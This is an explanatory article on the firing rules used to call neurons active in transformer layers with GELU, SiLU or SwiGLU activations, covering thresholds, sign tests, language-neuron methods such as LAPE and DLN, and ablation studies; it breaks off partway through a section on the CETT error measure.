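# Deciding when a neuron is active under GELU, SwiGLU and other smooth activation functions

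## Why smooth activation functions leave no clear off state

Most large language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector of numbers and revise that vector through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feedforward layers process each token separately and hold most of the model's parameters. A feedforward layer usually consists of several thousand neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the token's vector, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the layer's output.

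Engineers count active neurons because they hope to save time by skipping the inactive ones. Interpretability researchers look at which neurons respond to which words, and sometimes infer from shared active neurons that a model uses the same mechanism for two tasks or two languages. In networks with the older activation function ReLU, counting is simple because an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. Most current language models instead use GELU or SiLU, smooth functions that almost never output exactly zero, so the count depends on the choice of *firing rule*, the procedure that labels each neuron active or inactive on a given token.

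### Plain and gated layers

In a plain feedforward layer each neuron has read weights k, which determine what it responds to, and a write vector v, which it adds to the output. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, write the layer as a sum over its neurons. In slightly simplified notation:

FFN(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x) vₙ

Here x is the token's vector, the dot product kᵢ·x is the neuron's pre-activation, and f is the activation function. If f(kᵢ·x) is exactly 0, the neuron's term in the sum is also 0, so a program can skip it without changing the result.

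Most recent models use a gated layer, in one of the versions that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced. A gated neuron takes two readings of the token. One reading goes through the activation function, the other stays linear, and the neuron multiplies them:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x) × wᵢ

This version is called SwiGLU, after Swish, another name for SiLU. GEGLU uses GELU instead, and ReGLU uses ReLU. The number gᵢ·x is the *gate pre-activation*, and applying SiLU or GELU to it gives the *gate value*. The linear reading uᵢ·x is the *up value*. The *product* is the gate value times the up value. It scales the write vector wᵢ, and many papers call it the intermediate activation. The neuron's *output norm* is the length of the vector it adds to the layer, which equals the absolute value of the product times the length of wᵢ.

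Gating makes it harder to say when a neuron is active, even without a smooth activation function. The up value can have either sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a strong activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the same neuron can add its write vector in one context and subtract it in another. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *ReLU² Wins* that when the up value is zero, the neuron contributes nothing, however large the gate value.

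SwiGLU is now standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). There is little evidence that this is because it is smooth. Shazeer trained models of equal size and compute to fill in missing text and compared their log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Among plain layers, GELU (1.679) did not improve on ReLU (1.677). Among gated layers, ReGLU reached 1.645, SwiGLU 1.636 and GEGLU 1.633. Most of the gain came with the gate and a little more with the smooth curve, though each figure rests on one full-length run. Shazeer offered no explanation for the results.

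Later comparisons differ on the size of the benefit. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained gated models with SiLU and with ReLU. Validation loss was 2.122 for SiLU and 2.161 for ReLU at 1.5 billion parameters, and 1.974 and 2.043 at 3 billion. They suspect ReLU does worse because its gradient is zero for negative inputs, so a neuron stuck there stops learning. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports equivalent loss for the two functions at 1.5 billion parameters, and only slightly better task accuracy for SiLU.

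### The shapes of ReLU, SiLU and GELU

As *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) sets out, all three functions multiply the pre-activation z by a factor between 0 and 1 that never decreases as z rises. The factor differs for each function.

ReLU(z) = z × 1 if z is positive, z × 0 otherwise

SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z

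ReLU multiplies the pre-activation by a factor that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU and Swish, the activation function in SwiGLU, use factors that rise smoothly between 0 and 1 without reaching either, so they always give a negative output for a negative pre-activation.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | −0.015 | −0.000000006 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.072 | −0.0001 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.238 | −0.046 |
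| −1 | 0 | −0.269 | −0.159 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.189 | −0.154 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.762 | 1.954 |

On the negative side, both smooth curves dip and then rise back towards zero as z becomes more negative. *nGPT* (2024) gives SiLU's minimum as about −0.278, at z ≈ −1.278. The decimals match because the slope is zero where z = −1 − e^z, and at that point the function equals z + 1. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives GELU's slope as Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the normal density. This slope is zero near z = −0.75, where GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes SiLU's minimum as a "soft floor" that helps training by discouraging very large weights.

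The dip complicates drawing a line between on and off, because a more negative pre-activation can give an output closer to zero. SiLU gives −0.27 at −1, about the same at −1.6, and only −0.07 at −4. Ranking neurons by pre-activation can therefore give a different order from ranking them by gate value, whereas with ReLU the two rankings never conflict.

The floor also has different consequences in plain and gated layers. In a plain GELU layer, a neuron with a negative pre-activation contributes at most 0.17 times its write vector, which may well be negligible beside a neuron with an activation of 3 or 4. A gated neuron multiplies a similarly small number by an up value that has no fixed limit, so a gate value of −0.27 and an up value of 3 give a product of −0.81.

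Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from a neuron that a random mask turns either on or off. With probability Φ(z) the neuron passes z on unchanged, and otherwise it outputs zero. Its average output is Φ(z) × z, which is GELU. The neuron would be on about 16% of the time at z = −1, half the time at z = 0, and about 84% of the time at z = 1. They report training competitive networks on small image and speech tasks with the random mask as the only nonlinearity. Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, describes GELU as the average output of a hard gate that opens when z exceeds a threshold drawn at random from a normal distribution. SiLU has a matching interpretation, with σ(z) as the probability of being on.

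On either account, GELU averages over on and off states, so its output does not indicate which state the neuron was in. The probability that the imagined neuron was on can still be calculated, but calling it "inactive" at 16% or 40% requires a cutoff that is not part of GELU. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that GELU becomes ReLU as the spread of the normal distribution approaches zero, so a clear off state returns only when the randomness is removed.

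### How rare exact zeros are

ReLU outputs zero for every negative pre-activation z, whereas SiLU and GELU output zero only at z = 0. *The Sign Code* (2026) observes that if pre-activations vary continuously, the probability of landing exactly on that point is zero.

Lomeli and colleagues found that 0.0002% of gate values were exactly zero in their 1.5-billion-parameter model with SiLU, compared with 94.8% in the same architecture trained with ReLU. The model has 28 layers of 8,960 neurons, or about 251,000 gate values per token, so SiLU produced about one exact zero every two tokens, while ReLU produced about 238,000 per token. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic may well account for the few zeros under SiLU. If a neuron counts as active whenever its gate value is not exactly zero, practically every neuron in the SiLU model is active on every token.

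Part of the 94.8% sparsity measured in the ReLU model comes from dead neurons, not from selecting neurons to suit the token. Lomeli and colleagues found that many neurons in the model had gate weights close to zero, less than a thousandth of the average length. These neurons contribute almost nothing on any input, so they are wasted capacity. An engineer can safely skip a term that is exactly zero, but can't tell from the zero alone whether the neuron is dead or just inactive on that token.

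Li and colleagues, whose lazy neuron paper did much to establish that trained transformers activate few of their neurons, avoided the difficulty by working with ReLU. They call a neuron activated when its activation is strictly positive. Their language model, T5, already used ReLU, and they switched their image model, ViT, from GELU to ReLU so that they could measure sparsity more easily, by counting nonzero entries. The switch lowered accuracy only slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58% on a large image classification set, and meant they didn't have to choose a threshold. In T5, about half the entries were nonzero before training, as expected when random weights give positive and negative pre-activations equally often. After training, the average was 2.7%, with layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. These counts are unambiguous for ReLU networks, but they don't show what the same count would mean in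 the GELU version of ViT.

Hidden values in today's large language models are often near zero but hardly ever exactly zero, according to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025). Models that still use ReLU or its relatives are exceptions. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with squared ReLU, has 92.73% zeros in its feedforward layers. Some groups also train or retrain models with ReLU to get the zeros back.

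Treating all negative pre-activations as zero, as ReLU does, can seriously damage a model that uses a smooth activation function. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They picked out neurons whose pre-activations, collected over a text, have a distribution far from normal, and set only the negative gate pre-activations of those neurons to zero. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and doing it to 5% doubled perplexity in Qwen. With 1% of neurons altered, all three models became much worse at preferring a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The same operation on a random 1% did far less damage. When Kong and colleagues instead altered the neurons with the most nearly normal distributions, they had to alter between 20%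 and 50% of each layer to match the rise in perplexity.

The models use information from the negative side, but more in some neurons than in others. Discarding it for a randomly chosen handful of neurons does little harm, whereas in a small group it helps the model handle grammar. A rule that labels those neurons inactive whenever the gate is negative would mislabel the cases Kong and colleagues studied.

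### Eight neurons and three decisions

A SwiGLU layer with eight neurons can illustrate the choices. Suppose the neurons' write vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each neuron's output norm is then the absolute value of its product, and no neuron can cancel another's contribution, as it could in a real layer. The table gives the numbers for two tokens, A and B.

| Neuron | A: gate pre-activation | A: up value | A: gate value | A: product | B: gate pre-activation | B: up value | B: gate value | B: product |
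|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.76 | −1.76 | 2 | −2 | 1.76 | −3.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| 5 | −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 | −0.5 | 4 | −0.19 | −0.76 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.24 | −0.12 | −3 | 1 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 7 | −4 | 1 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
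| 8 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.27 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.02 |

None of the sixteen products is zero. If the layer had used ReLU with the same readings, neurons 5 to 8 would have been exactly zero on token A, and neurons 4, 5, 6 and 8 on token B. Four of the eight neurons would then have been unambiguously active on each token.

With SiLU, a firing rule must specify three things, and papers do not always state all of them. One is the *site*, the quantity to which the rule applies. Suppose a neuron counts as active when the absolute value at the site exceeds 0.5. For token A, seven neurons are active if the site is the gate pre-activation, all except neuron 4. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are active if it is the gate value, and neurons 1, 2 and 5 if it is the product. Neuron 3 is active only in the first of these two sets because its gate is open but its up value is close to zero, and neuron 5 only in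 the second because its gate is nearly closed but its up value is large.

A neuron can look strongly active before GELU and almost off after it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a GELU neuron whose pre-activation is between 3.5 and 3.9 on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", and between −6.4 and −7.2 on tokens that are mostly "is" and "are". The neuron responds most strongly to "is" and "are" if judged by the size of its pre-activation. But GELU shrinks those values to less than a billionth in magnitude, which is as close to off as the neuron gets. At its average pre-activation of −2, the neuron outputs about −0.05, which is tiny but still many millions of times larger in magnitude.

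Szatkowski and colleagues list four places where existing methods measure activity in gated layers: the layer's input (whose entries are not neurons of the layer), the up values, the gate values and the products. They remark that the choices behind these methods "can seem arbitrary", but some have practical reasons. Computing the gate values takes roughly a third of the layer's computation, while computing the products takes more than two thirds, so a program that uses the gate values to decide what to skip can save more work. An analyst who isn't concerned with speed has no such reason to use the gate values instead of the products.

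The number of active neurons also depends on the *cutoff*. On token A's absolute products, a cutoff of 0.5 leaves three neurons active, 0.1 leaves four, 0.06 leaves six, and 0.01 leaves all eight. Nothing in the layer makes one of these cutoffs the right one. Zhang and colleagues replace ReLU's cutoff of zero with a threshold on the output norm, which changes both the site and the cutoff. Choosing a cutoff also means deciding whether to ignore sign. If only products above +0.5 count, neuron 1 is the only active neuron on token A. Neuron 2 then counts as inactive, even though its product of −1.76 makes it the second largest contributor.

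The last decision is how to do the *pooling*, the step from single tokens to a text, a task or a whole dataset. With the cutoff still at 0.5 on absolute products, the *active set*, the neurons that the rule labels active, is {1, 2, 5} on token A and {2, 3, 5} on token B. Three of the eight neurons are active on each token, so the *activation ratio*, the share of neurons active per token, averages 3/8, and the *sparsity*, the remaining share, is 5/8. If a neuron counts as active on the text when it is active on at least one token, the set is {1, 2, 3, 5}, half the layer. If it must be active on every token, the set is {2, 5}. Averaging the absolute products over both tokens before applying the cutoff gives neuron 3 a value of 0.35, which is too low, so the set is {1, 2, 5}.

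Even with ReLU, which settles the other two decisions, measured sparsity depends on how activity is pooled. Zhang and colleagues average sparsity over tokens and layers, which describes a typical token. Li and colleagues also followed individual neurons in the first encoder layer of a pretrained T5 across 409,600 tokens. About 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than one token in ten, and the least active on about one in a hundred thousand. Yet every neuron in the layer was active at least once, so the layer would have no sparsity under a rule that counts a neuron as active if it fires on any token in the sample.

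## Counting a neuron as active when its gate is positive

The simplest firing rule for a smooth model is the one used for ReLU, which counts a neuron as active when its value is greater than zero. In a plain GELU layer, the test gives the same result before and after the activation function, because GELU never changes the sign of its input. ReLU would also give the same active set for the same pre-activations. In a gated layer, the gate pre-activation and the gate value have the same sign for the same reason, but the product of the gate value and the up value has the opposite sign when the up value is negative.

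On token A of the eight-neuron example, the gate is positive for neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the product is positive for neurons 1, 3, 4 and 8. Testing the product is worse here because it drops neuron 2, whose product is −1.76, and counts neuron 8, whose product is only 0.05. On token B, the gate is positive for neurons 1, 2, 3 and 7, and the product is positive for neurons 1, 3 and 7. The product test again misses neuron 2, whose product of −3.52 accounts for about two thirds of the layer's summed absolute products.

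### Four combinations of sign

The gate and the up value can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases. All of them occur on token A.

| Gate | Up value | Product | Largest possible size | Example on token A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | No fixed limit | Neuron 1: 2.86 |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | No fixed limit | Neuron 2: −1.76 |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | 0.28 times the up value | Neuron 5: −0.81 |
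| Negative | Negative | Positive | 0.28 times the up value | Neuron 8: 0.05 |

A strongly negative product is still a strong output, since the neuron subtracts its write vector instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both a neuron's up weights and its write vector leaves its behavior unchanged. Doing this to neuron 2 would change its product to +1.76, so a test of the product's sign would count it as active even though the layer's output would be the same. Reversing the gate weights does change the output, because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. The gate's sign therefore reflects what the network computes, unlike the product's sign, which depends on an arbitrary choice in how the weights are written.

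The gate's sign can also reverse what a neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron whose up weights and write vector point in the direction that represents "review" as the next word, and whose gate weights respond when the model expects a verb. When the gate is positive, the neuron reinforces "review" if it is already present in the token's vector. When the gate is weakly negative, the activation function's output is slightly negative too, so the neuron removes some of "review", but a rule based on the gate's sign would count it as inactive. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) later built *GLUScope*, an open-source tool for studying gated neurons. They argue that the four combinations of gate and up signs sometimes have quite different functions, and that positive activations alone don't explain a neuron.

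### Language activation probability entropy

The greater-than-zero rule became common in gated models largely through research on multilingual models. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) in *Language-Specific Neurons* to find neurons that respond mainly to one or two languages. They count a neuron as active when its gate value exceeds zero, and cite Nair and Hinton's 2010 paper on rectified linear units for this rule. They used the same test on LLaMA-2 and Mistral (SwiGLU), BLOOM (plain GELU) and OPT (ReLU). OPT is the only one of these models in which a neuron that fails the test always outputs exactly zero.

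LAPE starts with a firing rate for each neuron in each language. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through the model and recorded how often each neuron's gate value was positive. If pₖ is a neuron's firing rate in language k, the next two steps are:

qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₗ)

LAPE = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + qₗ log qₗ)

Dividing each firing rate by the sum of the rates gives shares that add up to 1. The entropy of those shares is low when one or two languages account for most of the firing, and highest when the neuron fires equally often in every language. If a neuron fires on 60% of tokens in one language and 10% in each of two others, the shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.74 using natural logarithms. Equal firing in the three languages would give 1.10.

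A neuron that fires on 6%, 1% and 1% of tokens in three languages has the same shares, and so the same entropy, as one that fires on 60%, 10% and 10%. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron to have an entropy in the lowest 1% and a firing rate in at least one language above the 95th percentile of all firing rates. For LLaMA-2 70B that percentile was 0.515, so a neuron's gate had to be positive on more than half the tokens of at least one language. A neuron that passes this threshold in several languages counts as specific to all of them, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. In LLaMA-2 70B, about 23,000 neurons received about 34,500 language labels, only 836 of them for English.

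The neurons that LAPE finds for a language do affect how well the model answers in it. Tang and colleagues set these neurons' activations to zero in LLaMA-2 70B and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Turning off the Chinese neurons lowered the average grade for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while turning off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Turning off the French neurons lowered the average grade for French from 4.19 to 2.50, but also lowered the one for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29.

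Tang and colleagues also tried a version of LAPE that kept the entropy calculation but replaced the firing rate with the neuron's mean activation. On LLaMA-2 7B, turning off the neurons this version selected interfered more with other languages than turning off those selected by the original. So ignoring the size of the activations doesn't seem to have hurt LAPE, and it may have helped, since a few very large values can dominate a mean but not a firing rate.

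Later papers use the same test with different settings. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) applies it to the gate values of Llama 3, but studies the scores of neurons in general instead of only the lowest 1%. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) selects 1% to 5% of neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses LAPE on programming languages, with minimum firing rates of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, and warns that the method depends heavily on its thresholds. A neuron's score also depends on which languages are included, because the entropy compares each language only with the others in the set.

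Pooling can change the result more than these settings. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) includes a baseline that labels a neuron active for a language if its value stays above zero throughout every sentence in that language. Without an entropy filter, this rule gives different languages large, overlapping sets of neurons. An analyst who uses the greater-than-zero test to label neurons by language still has to choose several parameters, even though the test itself has none.

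### The same test at the gate and at the product

Descriptions of LAPE don't always specify which value has to be positive. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) states the formula in terms of "the neuron activation", which in a gated layer could mean the gate value or the product.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often the gate value and the product were positive in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, using 50,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. In Llama, the gate value was positive 38% of the time in the first layer, 16% in a middle layer and 48% in the last, with an average of 25% over layers. In SmolLM3, the figure ranged from 18% to 46% and averaged 29%. The fraction of products that were positive was within 0.002 of 0.5 in every layer of both models.

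The activation ratio is therefore about a quarter under the gate rule and half under the product rule. Under the product rule, the ratio is the same at every depth, so it can't be used to distinguish layers, and the researchers report that it is also about the same in every language. Under the gate rule, the firing rate in the most active language is about three times that in the least active one. LAPE needs such differences because its entropy is close to the maximum for any neuron that fires equally often in all languages.

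The symmetry that Gerstner and Schütze describe probably explains why the product is positive about half the time on average. Training starts from random weights that favor neither sign, so a neuron whose product is positive 70% of the time is as likely as one where it is positive 30% of the time, and the average across a layer of thousands of neurons is close to 50%. Individual neurons can still be far from 50%, and some could have a product that is mostly positive in one language and mostly negative in another.

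To find out how much of this information LAPE could still use, the researchers selected neurons at each site and measured their *selectivity*. They replaced the activations of a language's neurons with those neurons' average activations in the other languages. Selectivity is the resulting increase in prediction error on the neurons' own language divided by the average increase on the others, so a value of 1 means the neurons matter equally for all languages. The table gives the results on Wikipedia text for LAPE, a variant that favors neurons with a high firing rate in at least one language, and the researchers' own method, Distribution-aware Language Neuron selection (DLN).

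| Model | Site used to select neurons | Site where activations were replaced | LAPE | LAPE variant | DLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gate | Gate | 22.8 | 126.0 | 273.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Product | Gate | 4.5 | 13.3 | 193.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Product | Product | 3.9 | 9.9 | 97.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Gate | Gate | 28.2 | 89.5 | 296.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Product | Gate | 7.4 | 8.8 | 187.3 |
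| SmolLM3-3B | Product | Product | 5.3 | 9.2 | 57.4 |

Selecting neurons by the sign of the product instead of the gate reduced LAPE's selectivity by 74% to 80%, and its variant's by about 90%. LAPE's selectivity still stayed well above 1, so the product's sign carries some information about language. But the sign test works much better on the gate, even though the product scales the neuron's output.

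### Comparing whole distributions instead of signs

Instead of using a cutoff at zero, DLN builds a histogram of each neuron's gate values in each language and measures how much area each pair of histograms shares. This overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. DLN then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. It assigns the neuron to the language or languages in the smaller group. In the main experiments, DLN selects the neurons for which this minimized overlap is in the lowest 1%.

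This procedure still needs a cutoff, which applies to neurons rather than activations. DLN can label a neuron as English or as Chinese and Japanese, but it doesn't determine whether the neuron is active on a given token. Although it could replace LAPE, it gives no activation ratio, so it isn't a firing rule.

DLN's advantage over LAPE is smaller than the twelvefold difference in their selectivity. Averaged over the seven languages in Llama, the DLN neurons raised prediction error on their own language by 1.20, about twice the 0.57 for the LAPE neurons, although DLN selected fewer neurons (2,972 compared with 4,587). The rest of the difference in selectivity comes from the denominator, the increase in error on other languages, which is close to zero for both methods.

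The result also depends on how the researchers disable the neurons. When they set activations to zero, as Tang and colleagues did, disabling DLN's neurons did more damage than disabling LAPE's in five of the seven languages in Llama, but LAPE's did more in four of the seven in Qwen3-4B. They also tested whether replacing activations with another average causes damage simply by moving them a long way. Moving the activations of randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised prediction error in Llama by only 0.013, which rules this out.

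Setting a neuron to zero may not turn it off, and English is the clearest example. DLN found 188 English neurons in Llama, with an average gate value of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on the other languages. About 70% of them had a negative average on English. Setting them to zero raised prediction error on English by 0.011, because they were already near zero there, while setting them to their average in the other languages raised it by 1.466.

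The researchers conclude that methods based on firing rates can't detect these neurons. That seems too strong for many of them, which could equally be described as on in every language except English. A sign test would show a low firing rate in English and a high one elsewhere. LAPE would then reject the neuron at the entropy step, because that step selects neurons whose firing is concentrated in a few languages. A neuron that fires equally in six languages and never in the seventh has an entropy of 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95. The sign test itself fails only for other neurons that DLN found, whose gate values have the same sign in every language but differ in size.

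The English neurons with negative averages also affect which language the model writes in. Setting them to their non-English average, while pushing another language's neurons towards their usual values for that language, switched the output from English to the intended language 75% of the time. The rate was 15% with the English neurons that have positive averages and 1% with LAPE's English neurons. This result would be expected if the neurons are normally off in English and push the model towards other languages when they are on, so it doesn't establish that the small negative values themselves carry information.

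### Whether a negative gate means silence

On token A, neuron 5 has a negative gate but the third largest output in the layer, more than six times the combined output of neurons 3 and 4. Under the gate rule, neurons 3 and 4 still count as active and neuron 5 as inactive.

Kong and colleagues tested whether real models depend on such outputs by setting negative gate pre-activations to zero in a small group of neurons with unusual distributions. They call these Wasserstein neurons because they find them by measuring their Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution. They compared altering the Wasserstein neurons, 1% of each layer, with altering a random 1%, and with altering enough ordinary neurons to match the rise in perplexity, so that both versions of the model were about equally bad at predicting text overall.

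The clearest effect was on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, a set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences on which guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein neurons | Random 1% | Control with matched perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

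In Llama and Mistral, setting the negative values of these few neurons to zero reduced scores on the grammar test almost to chance, while the control with matched perplexity did no harm. On eight tests of science, common sense and reading comprehension, the control did more harm. Llama lost about 4 percentage points on average with the Wasserstein neurons altered and about 11 with the matched control. The damage to grammar is therefore not just a side effect of making the model worse overall. The evidence from Qwen is weaker, because its grammar score fell less and the two changes did about the same harm on the other tests.

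Kong and colleagues then tried other changes to the activation function of the Wasserstein neurons. Replacing SiLU with ReLU on the positive side only, so that positive inputs passed through unchanged, made little difference. Setting the positive side to zero did more damage than setting the negative side to zero. Reversing the sign of the negative outputs without changing their size had the largest effect. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2277, more than setting the positive side to zero in the same share of neurons.

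Reversing an output's sign changes it by twice as much as setting it to zero, so it should do more damage. But that difference is unlikely to explain a 350-fold rise in perplexity, since setting the negative side of 2% of neurons to zero only doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral. If these negative values had little effect on the rest of the network, reversing them would have done little.

A neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a model with plain GELU layers, suggests how a model can use negative values. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens that were similar as inputs but had very different pre-activations in this neuron. The ten most separated pairs were mostly grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative, one much more so than the other. GELU's output returns towards zero for very negative inputs, so the neuron had a noticeable output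 on the less negative token and almost none on the more negative one. A sign test would count the neuron as inactive on both tokens and miss this difference.

It is less clear how common this is. In nearly every layer of Pythia 1.4B, both values were negative in at least 30% of the most separated pairs. Such pairs were much rarer in Llama, where one value was usually positive and the other negative. The Llama layers with more pairs of negative values also lost more grammatical accuracy when Kong and colleagues set negative values to zero. They treat this correlation as only suggestive, because that change necessarily erases the difference between two negative values.

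There is still a good case for using the gate rule as a rough description of a typical neuron. The positive side carries more of the signal, even in the neurons that Kong and colleagues singled out, and the model depends much less on the negative side of ordinary neurons. In the eight-neuron example, neurons with a positive gate account for 82% of the summed absolute products on token A and 81% on token B. The rule also needs no calibration data, so two researchers with the same model and text will get the same active set. A magnitude cutoff would count neuron 5 as active, but researchers would have to choose the cutoff.

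The rule is much less suitable for deciding which neurons a program can skip or for claiming that a neuron plays no part in a task. Both uses assume that a neuron with a negative gate contributes nothing, which is false for some of the neurons that matter most for grammar.

### Percentiles in place of zero

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) replaced the zero threshold with a percentile because negative activations can also carry information. Their method counts a neuron as relevant to a language when its activation exceeds the 90th percentile. It then ranks neurons by how often this happens and selects the same number of top-ranked neurons for each language. Unlike LAPE, it scores each language separately. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, it and LAPE selected largely different neurons.

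As Mondal and colleagues write the formula, it compares each neuron's activations in a language with the 90th percentile of those same activations. Any neuron exceeds that value about 10% of the time, so all neurons would get nearly the same score and the ranking would mean little. Elsewhere they describe the cutoff as a percentile of the "overall activation distribution". A percentile taken over all neurons or all languages would avoid the problem, but it would be a different rule, and a percentile over all languages would again depend on the language set.

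Mondal and colleagues also question whether zero is the right value for turning a neuron off. They set the selected neurons to either zero or their 10th percentile, a low value typical of a neuron's least active moments, and had the models answer questions about a text. For the neurons that the percentile method selected in Mistral Nemo, the share of exactly correct answers in Chinese was 47% before the change, 48% with the neurons at zero and 0% with them at their 10th percentile. In Vietnamese, the corresponding shares were 39%, 39% and 0%.

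The results for LAPE's neurons don't fit this pattern as well. Setting them to zero in Llama lowered the score from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi. Setting them to the 10th percentile instead lowered the Hindi score only to 37%. Zero was disruptive for some neurons and close to normal for others, much as with the English neurons that DLN found.

A cutoff set at a percentile of each neuron's own activations is also a poor way to measure sparsity. If the cutoff is the 90th percentile, every neuron is active on about 10% of tokens, so the layer's activation ratio is about 10% for any model.

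## Fixed magnitude thresholds

A magnitude rule counts a neuron as active when the absolute value at its site is larger than a threshold. Unlike the gate-sign rule, it can count neuron 5 of the eight-neuron example as active on token A. Researchers choose a fixed threshold before the model processes the token, usually from a sample of text, so the number of active neurons can vary between tokens. Other rules set the threshold relative to the token's own values.

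### The gate value, the product and the output norm

SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so any cutoff above 0.28 on the absolute gate value makes every neuron with a negative gate inactive, whatever its up value. A lower cutoff makes some of these neurons active, but not necessarily the ones with the largest outputs. With a cutoff of 0.15, a neuron is active if its gate pre-activation is above about 0.27 or between about −2.9 and −0.37. On token A, neurons 5, 6 and 8 would all be active, although neuron 8's product is only 0.05.

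The product includes the up value, but its size depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, much as its sign does. Dividing neuron 5's up weights by 3 and multiplying its write vector by 3 would leave the layer's output unchanged on every token. But the neuron's product on token A would shrink from −0.81 to −0.27, so it would no longer count as active under a magnitude cutoff of 0.5.

The output norm stays the same under this rescaling because it multiplies the absolute product by the length of the write vector. It can also rank neurons differently from the product. If neuron 5's write vector had length 3 and its up weights were unchanged, its output norm on token A would be 2.42, compared with 1.76 for neuron 2, although its product would still be less than half the size of neuron 2's. If only two neurons could be kept, keeping neurons 1 and 2, which have the largest products, would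 remove a vector 59% as long as the layer's full output, while keeping neurons 1 and 5, which have the largest output norms, would remove one 43% as long.

How much this matters in a real model depends on how widely its write vectors vary in length. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a small activation can have a large effect if the weights it multiplies are large, but they use the activation's magnitude alone because it works well in practice.

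The output norm is also less convenient for saving computation. A program can calculate the lengths of the write vectors once and store them, but it still needs both the gate value and the up value to calculate the norm. Zhang and colleagues, who define activity by output norm, therefore trained a network for each layer, about 6% of the layer's size, to predict which neurons would exceed the cutoff.

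### Measuring the error from inactive neurons

Zhang and colleagues judge a cutoff by how much of the layer's output would disappear if a program skipped the inactive neurons. They call their measure *cumulative errors of tail truncation*, or CETT:

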